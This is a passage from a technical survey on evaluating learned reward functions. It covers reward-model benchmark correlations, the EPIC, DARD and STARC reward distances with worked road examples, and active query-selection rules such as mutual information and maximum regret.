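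Accuracy also ignores the size of reward differences, which affects the policy. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Under the standard formula, which Frankel and colleagues set out, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely, the penalty strength is 1, and the better response's reward is 1 higher, the best policy picks the better response 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by five raises this to 99% but leaves the accuracy unchanged.

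*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares benchmark scores with results from two uses of a reward model. Best-of-n sampling generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy to produce responses with higher rewards. Among eight strong reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best result after PPO, 60.7, and the one with the highest score produced 59.8.

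The published scores allow us to calculate how well this benchmark and several others predicted the results for these eight models:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-n | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| RewardBench | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| RMBench | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.11 | −0.48 |

With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. One of the ten correlations does, which could easily be luck. The results from best-of-n and PPO are almost uncorrelated (0.01), so within this group a reward model's usefulness for one barely predicts its usefulness for the other.

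A benchmark might still identify bad reward models even if it can't pick the best of several good ones. All eight models in this comparison were strong, and a narrow range of quality weakens correlations. The PPO results differ by at most 1.2 points, so if repeating a training run changed its result by even half a point, no benchmark could predict the order reliably. *RewardBench 2* concludes that developers should consider how well a reward model matches the policy it will train, as well as its benchmark score.

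*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual preferences, calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". It reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have. If the other benchmarks' correlations are as low as those in the group of eight, a significantly higher one could still leave much of the difference between policies unexplained. Policy results are also an imperfect standard because, as Yu and colleagues point out, they depend on the training algorithm and on chance. A developer choosing between two reward models with similar accuracy would therefore need to train a policy with each, preferably more than once.

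## Distances between whole reward functions: EPIC, DARD and STARC

When an experimenter can evaluate both the true reward function and the learned one, the simplest way to compare them is by the values they assign to the same behaviour. This also works when the reward functions are neural networks, and it doesn't require training a policy.

For the car passenger's three routes, the rewards under the estimate (0.2, −3, 0.5) have a correlation of 0.999 with the true rewards, although the cosine between the estimated and true weights is only 0.56. The estimate (3.9, −1, 2) has a higher cosine, 0.81, but a correlation of 0.01, because it gives the motorway and the ring road almost equal rewards and the village road a much lower one. Both estimates have zero regret. Unlike the cosine, the correlation doesn't depend on the features' units.

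In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave and colleagues convert a correlation ρ into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The two estimates are 0.02 and 0.70 from the true reward. When the correlated numbers are total rewards over complete runs, the measure is called episode return correlation. If the runs start in different states, a harmless change to the reward called potential shaping can make this measure fail.

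### Potential shaping on a two-lane road

Suppose a car is in either the slow lane or the fast lane, and at each step it can stay or change lanes. The passenger gains 2 for every step that ends in the fast lane and loses 1 for every lane change. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before.

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

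γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Most of these additions cancel out over a run. After two steps, they add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). As the run gets longer, discounting shrinks the latest state's term, here γ²Φ(s₂), towards zero. The returns of all policies with the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the policies keep their order.

The table shows the passenger's reward before and after shaping with a potential of 0 for the slow lane and 10 for the fast lane. The last column shows the reward of a different passenger, who gains 2 for every step that ends in the slow lane and also loses 1 for every lane change.

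| Move | True reward | Shaped true reward | Slow-lane passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to slow | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow to fast | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Fast to slow | −1 | −11 | 1 |
| Fast to fast | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The shaped reward seems to penalize staying in the fast lane, but it penalizes leaving even more, so the best policy is still to move to the fast lane and stay there. The slow-lane passenger wants the reverse. The root-mean-square difference from the true reward is 6.1 for the shaped reward and 2.0 for the slow-lane passenger's reward, so by raw distance the equivalent reward is about three times as far away as the one that leads to the opposite behaviour.

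Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies whatever the starting state and however the environment responds to actions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding anything other than potential shaping changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

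### EPIC in three steps

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step replaces each reward function R with a standard version that is the same for every shaped copy of R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken. S, S′ and A are independent random draws, with S and S′ from a distribution over states and A from a distribution over actions. The experimenter chooses both distributions. The averaged terms remove the part of each reward that comes from the potentials of s and s′.

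On the two-lane road, with both lanes equally likely, the shaped reward averages 3 for moves from the slow lane, −7 for moves from the fast lane and −2 overall. Its standard value for moving from slow to fast is therefore 6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. The unshaped reward also gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The table below adds a third person, the change-averse passenger, who likes the fast lane as much as the original passenger but loses 3 for every lane change instead of 1.

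| Move | True reward, shaped or not | Slow-lane passenger | Change-averse passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to slow | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow to fast | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fast to slow | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Fast to fast | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The second step correlates the standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The third step converts the correlation into a Pearson distance. If the four moves are equally likely, the true reward and its shaped copy have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. The slow-lane passenger's reward has a correlation of −0.6 with the true reward, so the distance is √(1.6/2), or about 0.89. This distance is below 1 because both passengers dislike changing lanes.

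The change-averse passenger's reward has a correlation of 0.87 with the true reward and a distance of 0.26 from it, although both have the same best policy. The best policies would differ on a road where traffic forced the car out of the fast lane after every step. The original passenger would still want to move over each time, while the change-averse passenger would rather stay in the slow lane. Gleave and colleagues built a similar pair of rewards on a small grid, with a distance of 0.27 between them. The two have the same best policy unless the agent sometimes slips and moves in the wrong direction.

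The distance depends heavily on the coverage distribution. If the distribution includes only moves that start in the fast lane, the distance between the true reward and the change-averse passenger's reward is 0. If it includes only moves that start in the slow lane, the distance is 1, the largest possible.

### How much reward a given EPIC distance can lose

A small EPIC distance limits regret. For a finite environment, Gleave and colleagues prove that

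regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the behaviour of the best policies under the true and learned rewards. If either policy makes a transition with probability p at some time step, the coverage distribution must give that transition a probability of at least p/K. If it leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit. A related theorem covers continuous environments whose rewards vary smoothly.

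The limit is often too loose to be informative. On the two-lane road, where K is 4, the formula gives a limit of more than 100 on the loss measured by the slow-lane passenger's reward, but no policy there can lose more than 5. The limit falls that low only at distances below about 0.03. With 100 states and four actions, a uniform distribution over every combination of state, action and next state can have a K as high as 40,000. Leaving out impossible transitions reduces K. The theorem is useful mainly because the limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in an environment the experimenter hasn't tested.

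But a large distance doesn't imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that regret is always zero in an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes.

EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality. If a benchmark's stand-in reward is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. When the true reward is hard to query, a benchmark designer can therefore query it once and then compare many learners with the stand-in.

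For real people, whose true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distance from one another. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at similar results. That argument is weaker if the methods share an assumption. For example, ten learners with the same wrong model of the person could all learn similar, wrong rewards.

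### EPIC distance and trained policies in a maze

Gleave and colleagues first tested whether EPIC could recognise equivalent rewards in a task where a point accelerates along a line towards a target. EPIC gave two equivalent pairs distances below 0.001. Episode return correlation gave one of these pairs a distance of 0.56 because the runs started in random places. A method that searches for the nearest equivalent reward gave the same pair a distance of 0.58 because its search was inaccurate. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards would have taken over four hours.

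Gleave and colleagues ran their main experiment in PointMaze, where a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward functions by regression on labels from the known true reward, from comparisons, and from demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one with three coverage distributions: random actions, an expert's actions, and a mixture that switches between them. They then trained new policies on each reward and scored them with the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

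| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True reward, original maze | True reward, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
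| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, the two with small distances produced good policies in both mazes and the two with large distances produced bad ones. This result is useful, but four rewards are too few to give more than weak evidence that EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality. In the changed maze, the reward learned from comparisons produced a better policy than the regression reward did, although the regression reward was closer to the true reward. It also produced a better policy than the true reward did, so the difference must come at least partly from policy training.

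The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, far better than new policies trained on those rewards. Gleave and colleagues infer that the AIRL rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original policies made, but unreliable for the other transitions that new policies made. If the experimenters had scored only the original policies, they would have missed the problem.

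The last reward in the table, Mirage, was designed to defeat the measures. It equals the true reward almost everywhere, but pays more near a false goal on the far side of the wall. Neither the random policy nor the expert goes there often, so Mirage's distance from the true reward is tiny under both coverage distributions. Under the mixture, the expert's actions lead past the wall and the random ones lead to the false goal, so the distance is 0.40.

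The distribution can also make a good reward look bad. When it came from random actions confined to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, above the distances for the reward learned from comparisons (0.463) and one of the AIRL rewards (0.558). When it consisted of unrelated pairs of states, most of which were physically impossible transitions, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.398. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers plausible transitions broadly without including many impossible ones.

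### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's first step draws the next state independently of the current one, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions even if the coverage distribution contains only possible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Such moves never appear in training, so the learned reward for them is likely to be arbitrary, and the averages in EPIC's formula spread that error to the values computed for ordinary moves.

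Their alternative is the dynamics-aware reward distance, or DARD. It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the model predicts after s, and S″ a state it predicts after s′. The result still ignores potential shaping. The final term uses a move from S′ to S″, which may still be impossible because S″ was predicted to follow s′ rather than S′, but it is usually much closer to a possible move than teleporting is. DARD then converts the correlation into a distance as EPIC does.

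Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target. The table gives their results with random actions as the coverage distribution. "Noise if impossible" is a shaped copy of the true reward that returns random noise for impossible moves. "Regression, shuffled" is a reward trained on unrelated pairs of states, so its training data includes the kinds of moves EPIC evaluates.

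| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true reward earned | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: true reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise if impossible | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

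The shuffled training makes Wulfe and colleagues' diagnosis convincing. The two regression rewards led to equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but training one of them on impossible moves cut its EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014.

In Reacher, EPIC put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, even though the policy trained on the comparison reward earned 60% less. The gap between the two EPIC distances is only about one and a half times its standard error, so EPIC is better described as failing to distinguish the two rewards than as misranking them. DARD ranked them correctly, with a gap of about five standard errors.

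The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. A distance of 0.064 accompanied a 60% loss in Reacher, while a distance of 0.110 accompanied a loss of about 10% in Bouncing Balls, both compared with the regression reward. A threshold for "close enough" in one environment therefore can't be reused in another.

DARD worked nearly as well when it used a neural network trained to predict the next state. The exception was Reacher with an expert's actions, where small prediction errors lowered the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143.

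DARD works poorly when every move available from a state earns nearly the same reward, because subtracting the average of nearby moves then leaves mostly noise. This happened when Wulfe and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, where each time step is short. The distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. With time steps five times as long, it was 0.016 under DARD and 0.006 under EPIC. They conclude that DARD should be used only where at least some nearby moves earn clearly different rewards. Unlike EPIC, DARD also assumes that the environment will respond to actions in deployment much as it did when the experimenter modeled it.

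### STARC and the worst-case loss

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances called standardised reward comparison metrics. Each metric standardises both rewards, normalises them and then measures the distance between the results.

The standardising step removes potential shaping and a second harmless change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose an attempt to overtake succeeds half the time. A reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 2 for either outcome. A policy cannot control which outcome occurs, so both rewards rank all policies identically. If an action has only one possible outcome, a designer can freely change the rewards for all the impossible ones.

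One standardising formula, called value-adjusted levelling, removes both changes:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is a next state that can follow action a in state s, and V(s) is the value, under R, of following some fixed policy from s. That policy can simply choose actions at random. The normalising step divides c(R) by its size to remove the scale of the reward, and the final step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards. If both size and distance are measured with the L₂ (straight-line) norm, the score runs from 0 to 2.

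On the two-lane road every move is possible and its outcome is certain, so this formula gives the same standard values as EPIC's. The scores are 1.79 for the slow-lane passenger and 0.51 for the change-averse one, exactly twice the EPIC distances.

The distances come apart on a road with three lanes. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ending a step in the left lane, 0 for the middle and −1 for the right, and the car can move at most one lane per step. A network learns the correct reward for all seven possible moves but gives −100 for an impossible jump between the outer lanes. A second network also gives −100 for the jumps, but has learned the preferences of somebody who wants the right lane as much as the first person wants the left. With γ at 0.5 and all possible moves equally likely, the results are:

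| Comparison | Relation between the preferences | EPIC | DARD | STARC (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and first network | Identical | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0 |
| First network and second network | Opposite | 0.04 | 0.17 | 2 |

EPIC and DARD both assign a smaller distance to the opposite preferences than to the identical ones. DARD does so because its last term still includes jumps between the outer lanes. This example is a harsher test than most learned rewards would be, because the penalty of 100 is deliberately extreme and having only three lanes makes it hard to keep DARD's comparisons near possible moves.

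### What the two bounds guarantee

Skalse and colleagues measure a broader kind of regret than the loss between two best policies. Suppose training changes a policy π₁ into π₂ without lowering its score under the learned reward. They ask how much true reward the change could lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. With J for a policy's value under the true reward and d for the distance, the upper bound is:

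J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen metric but not on the two reward functions. The lower bound uses another constant, L, and guarantees that the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d for some pair of policies. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The distance is zero only when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

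The change-averse passenger's reward shows why this kind of regret is stricter. It has the same best policy as the true reward, so ordinary regret is zero. Suppose the car starts in the slow lane, moves to the fast lane, and then has a one in six chance of dropping back at each step, moving over again whenever it does. The change-averse passenger values this policy at 0, the same as staying in the slow lane forever, while the original passenger values it at 2.46 and the slow lane at 0. Training on the change-averse reward could therefore move the car from this policy to staying in the slow lane, losing 82% of the available true reward. This matters in practice because training often stops before it finds the best policy.

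The proofs show that U and L exist, but a user who measures a distance of 0.5 can't tell how much reward is at risk without knowing the values of U and L. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both kinds of bound stays within fixed multiples of a STARC distance. They conclude that STARC distances can't be substantially improved. Even so, two distances that differ by a limited factor can rank two learners differently.

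Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither bound. In any environment, there are reward functions with opposite preferences and an EPIC distance as close to 0 as one likes. In the three-lane road example, a larger penalty for the jumps would push the distance below 0.04. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds because it multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward, which includes the huge penalties. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be compared with the reward an agent could actually gain or lose.

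To show that the lower bound is missing, they use two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and a small amount if it moves to another, and the second swaps these values. Under both rewards, the best policy in every environment is to take that action in that state as often as possible. When the small amount is 0.1, γ is 0.5, and there are two states, two actions and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.74, slightly more than for unrelated rewards.

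DARD also lacks the lower bound in some environments. The proof uses three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. All policies are then equally good, but the DARD distance can still be positive because of rewards for impossible moves. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD has an upper bound. It appears to have none in the three-lane road example, because a larger penalty would push the DARD distance of 0.17 towards zero as well, while the preferences stay opposite.

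### Correlation with regret in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. The environments had 32 states, four actions and random transition rules that made many moves impossible. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with regret between best policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling, a STARC metric, all with L₂ distance. Squaring these correlations suggests that EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and value-adjusted levelling for about 73%.

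The comparison used uniform distributions over all states, which put EPIC at a disadvantage by giving a lot of weight to impossible moves. Gleave and colleagues advise against doing this. But the STARC metrics' advantage didn't depend on one choice of formula. Value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's standardising step in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalising and distance formulas.

The choice of those formulas also affects the correlation. Replacing L₂ distance with the sum of absolute differences raised the STARC correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. An unsuitable pair of formulas cut the correlation for EPIC's standardising step from 0.778 to 0.052. Experimenters who report a distance should therefore say which formulas they used.

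In large environments, experimenters have to estimate the distance from samples, which can distort it. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher with four rewards whose relation to the true one they knew, at least roughly:

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Extra target with a smaller reward | Small | 1.26 |
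| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Exact opposite | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, so they could still rank learners, but an equivalent reward scored 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the method sums absolute values, so noise accumulates instead of cancelling out.

### Plotting a distance during training

All three distances compare the learned reward with another reward function, so a measure of convergence on the truth needs the true reward or a trusted stand-in. They differ in what else they need:

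| Distance | Information about the environment | Proven limit on lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Distributions of states, actions and transitions | For the two best policies, if the coverage is adequate |
| DARD | The same distributions and a transition model | None |
| STARC | The ability to sample next states | For any two policies, in a finite environment |

STARC doesn't require a written model of the environment, because an experimenter can collect next states by running the simulator. But its guarantee applies only to that environment, so if a wall in a maze moves, the experimenter has to recalculate the distance.

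None of these distances requires training a policy on the learned reward, so an experimenter can calculate one after every few answers and plot it as a learning curve. Gleave and colleagues saved rewards at intervals during training in PointMaze and plotted their EPIC distance alongside the regret of policies trained on them. The two curves followed each other closely. Rewards learned by regression or from comparisons converged quickly on both measures, while those learned by AIRL converged more slowly and less stably. This is better evidence that EPIC distance tracks regret than the final distances alone, because it covers many rewards between bad and good. EPIC can also guide the choice of queries.

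The coverage distribution should stay the same for the whole curve. If it comes from the learner's current policy, the distance can rise or fall because the policy visits new places, even when the learned reward hasn't changed. It also helps to plot the measured distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. In theory this distance is 0, so anything above 0 is estimation error. In the Reacher test, a perfect learner's curve would have levelled off near 0.90, and without that reference line the learner would have seemed to stop improving halfway.

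## Choosing queries by the measure that will judge the result

A learner that picks its own queries needs a rule for choosing them, and each rule is designed to improve a particular measure. Scoring the weights favours a rule designed to narrow them down, while scoring behaviour favours one designed to avoid serious mistakes. The ranking of two learners can therefore depend on which measure the experimenter chose.

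### Mutual information

The standard rule picks the question whose answer should tell the learner most about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, score each question by its mutual information with the weights, which is the expected fall in the posterior's entropy. They show that it equals a difference between two uncertainties:

mutual information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

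The first term is the learner's uncertainty about how the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when she answers, averaged over the weights she might have. Suppose a robot is learning how fast she wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, so the first term is as high as it can be. But she can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the second term is almost as high and the question scores close to zero.

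The method of Sadigh and colleagues, which removes as many candidate weights as possible, has no such second term. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under this method, even though the answer would provide no information. The method works in practice because the numerical search usually finds a different question.

In simulations with 100 random users on each of four tasks, choosing queries by mutual information produced higher cosine alignment than Sadigh's method after the same number of queries. Cosine alignment was the only measure of accuracy, and it suits a rule that tries to estimate the weights precisely. A study with people provides more independent evidence. Fifteen people answered questions from both methods about driving and ball tossing, then compared trajectories produced by the weights each method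 had learned. They significantly preferred the trajectories from mutual information (p < 0.05).

Entropy includes uncertainty about every weight, whether or not the weight affects what the robot will do. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that fetches food and can ask how much a person likes each of four items. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A learner trying to estimate the whole reward function would ask about all four. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the related argument that criteria from classical experimental design, which many learners use, don't fit the structure of preference learning.

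### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by the reward at stake. Their learner takes two candidate weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and finds the best path for each, P₁ and P₂. It then calculates how much the person would lose if one candidate were true and the robot followed the other's path:

score = p(w₁) p(w₂) [loss of P₂ under w₁ + loss of P₁ under w₂]

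For rewards, the loss is 1 minus the relative reward. The learner shows the person the two paths with the highest score. For the car passenger, the ring road is the best path under both candidate sets of weights, (0.2, −3, 0.5) and (3.9, −1, 2). Each candidate's best path has zero loss under the other's weights, so the learner would never ask a question to tell the two candidates apart.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with mutual information over ten queries, with 200 simulated users per task. They measured weight error as (1 − cosine)/2 and path error as the fraction by which the chosen path's cost exceeded the lowest possible cost.

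| Task | Weight error | Path error | Chance of a correct answer: mutual information, maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | Lower for mutual information | About equal | 0.84, 0.94 |
| Driving, extra features | Little progress by either | Lower for maximum regret | 0.92, 0.96 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Equally poor | Much lower for maximum regret | 0.99, 0.99 |

Mutual information had lower weight error in the simple driving task, and the two methods were roughly tied on that measure in the two larger tasks. But maximum regret had clearly lower path error in both larger tasks. In the mobile robot task, it converged in nearly all runs after five queries, while mutual information still had a mean path error of about 0.15 after eight. Even in simple driving, maximum regret had lower path error from the second query to the eighth, after which mutual information was slightly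 better.

The last column shows a side benefit of choosing queries by maximum regret. When a lot is at stake between two paths, their rewards also differ a lot, so the simulated user rarely picks the wrong one. This may explain part of the method's success.

Maximum regret was also designed to reduce path error. To defend this measure, Wilde and colleagues tested how well path error and weight error each predict performance elsewhere, using 200 random estimates for each of 40 users. In driving, path error in one scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in other scenes, compared with 0.28 for weight error. With the extra features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the mobile robot task, neither error predicted performance elsewhere, because each weight concerned one area of the building and a new route might cross different areas. The 0.92 correlation may also be unusually high,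 since Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found a mean correlation of only 0.48 between driving scenes.

The rule is computationally demanding because the learner must find the best path for every candidate it considers. It also limits the questions to comparisons between these paths. Lindner and colleagues remove this limit. Their learner finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks whatever question is most informative about that difference, such as how a person would rate a single state.

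How much the choice of rule matters depends on the environment. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built one rule to learn the reward and another to lower regret, and scored both on posterior entropy and regret in 16 random grids of each type. In 10-by-10 grids with only two starting squares, the regret rule reached zero true regret by the 50th query, while the reward rule lagged. In 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well on both measures. The regret rule's advantage in the larger grids came from weighting each square by how often the agent would visit it, and without that weighting it did no better than the reward rule.

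### A rule for any measure

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose the measure, f(w, w′), which is higher when the reward functions with weights w and w′ are more alike. Ideally, the learner would choose queries that raise f(w, w*), where w is a sample from its posterior and w* is the true weights. Because w* is unknown, the learner substitutes another posterior sample for it. If the prior and the model of the person are right, w* has exactly the same distribution as such a sample, so the substitution is correct on average. If either is wrong, the samples can converge on the wrong reward, just as entropy can fall while the posterior concentrates on the wrong weights.

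The learner therefore picks the question Q after which two posterior samples should agree best:

score(Q) = Σ P(q) × E[f(w, w′) after answer q]

The sum is over the possible answers q. Computing it directly is slow because the learner would have to sample a new posterior for each answer to each question it considers. With 1,000 possible questions and two answers to each, choosing one query would take 2,000 rounds of sampling.

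Bayes' rule removes the need for this. The probability of w after answer q is its current probability times P(q | w) / P(q). Two samples bring in two such factors, and the P(q) in front of the expectation cancels one of the two divisions by P(q). This leaves

score(Q) = Σ E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q)

where w and w′ now come from the current posterior and P(q) is the average of P(q | w) over it. The learner can draw one set of samples and use it for every question. It gives more weight to pairs of samples that would both have produced the answer.

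Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of w's posterior probability after the answer. This f doesn't depend on w′, so it no longer compares two reward functions, and the average of P(q | w′) cancels against P(q). This leaves the expected log probability of w under the new posterior, which is minus the expected entropy. The current entropy is the same for every question, so minimising the expected new entropy is the same as maximising mutual information.

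### A weight that matters to few trajectories

Suppose a passenger either likes or dislikes speed, and either likes or dislikes tunnels, with all four combinations equally likely. In 95% of the choices the car will face, the options differ only in speed. In the other 5%, they differ only in whether they use a tunnel. The learner can ask the passenger one question, about either speed or tunnels. She picks the option she prefers 90% of the time if the question is about speed, and 95% of the time if it is about tunnels. Let f be the share of the car's choices on which two reward functions pick the same option.

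After an answer about speed, one of the two attitudes to speed has a probability of 0.9, so two posterior samples share an attitude to speed with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They still agree about tunnels half the time. Their expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.80. The same calculation for the tunnel question gives 0.52.

| Question | Mutual information (nats) | Expected agreement | Choices the car then gets right |
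|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.37 | 0.80 | 88% |
| Tunnels | 0.49 | 0.52 | 52% |

The tunnel question scores higher on mutual information because she answers it more reliably. A learner that asks it ends up with lower entropy, but its car makes the right choice barely more than half the time. Ellis and colleagues describe the general problem that a weight affecting few trajectories adds as much to the entropy as one affecting nearly all of them.

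### Log-likelihood, EPIC and the ρ-projection

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. One uses log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that each reward function gives to the answers the other would prefer. Another is the negative of the EPIC distance, which compares reward functions after removing potential-based shaping.

The third is based on the ρ-projection, which Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. They calculated the Boltzmann probability of choosing an expert's trajectory over random ones with the same start and length. Potential shaping has almost no effect on this probability if the trajectories are long. Ellis and colleagues instead take two reward functions, calculate the Boltzmann probability of every trajectory in a chosen set under each,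 and measure the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

The measure is described as comparing how two reward functions rank trajectories, but it also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. The passenger's true rewards for the motorway, ring road and village road are 1.7, 2.3 and 2.0, which give probabilities of 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32. Doubling her weights keeps the order but changes the probabilities to 0.16, 0.54 and 0.30, a distance of 0.13 from the true ones. Swapping the rewards of the motorway and the village road gets the order wrong, but gives a smaller distance of 0.12.

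### Three tests in a changed domain

In all three experiments, the learner asked its questions in one domain and the experimenters scored its reward function in another. The designer supplied trajectories from the target domain to calculate f. Simulated users answered according to the Boltzmann model, with β set so that about 95% of answers matched the true reward.

The first experiment used made-up trajectories with 15 features and 50 random sets of true weights. In the source domain, every feature followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the target domain, ten of the features took values very close to −1 or 1. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection rules both beat mutual information on both measures, and each did best on its own measure. The ten altered features have almost the same mean and spread in both domains, so no weight becomes much more important on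 average. The experiment therefore supports the general method but doesn't isolate the problem in the tunnel example.

The second experiment simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient and must learn where to hold the spoon. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was meant for a Jaco arm. The reward was minus the distance from the spoon to an unknown goal, so it was not a weighted sum of features. Over 100 runs, the rules built on log-likelihood, EPIC and the ρ-projection each beat mutual information on all three measures.

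For the third, Ellis and colleagues took comments from two Reddit forums. They trained the learner with queries about writing quality in a forum for veterinary questions and tested the result on a philosophy forum. Each comment had scores for sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post. In place of real people's preferences, they used 50 random weightings of these scores to represent different views of good writing.

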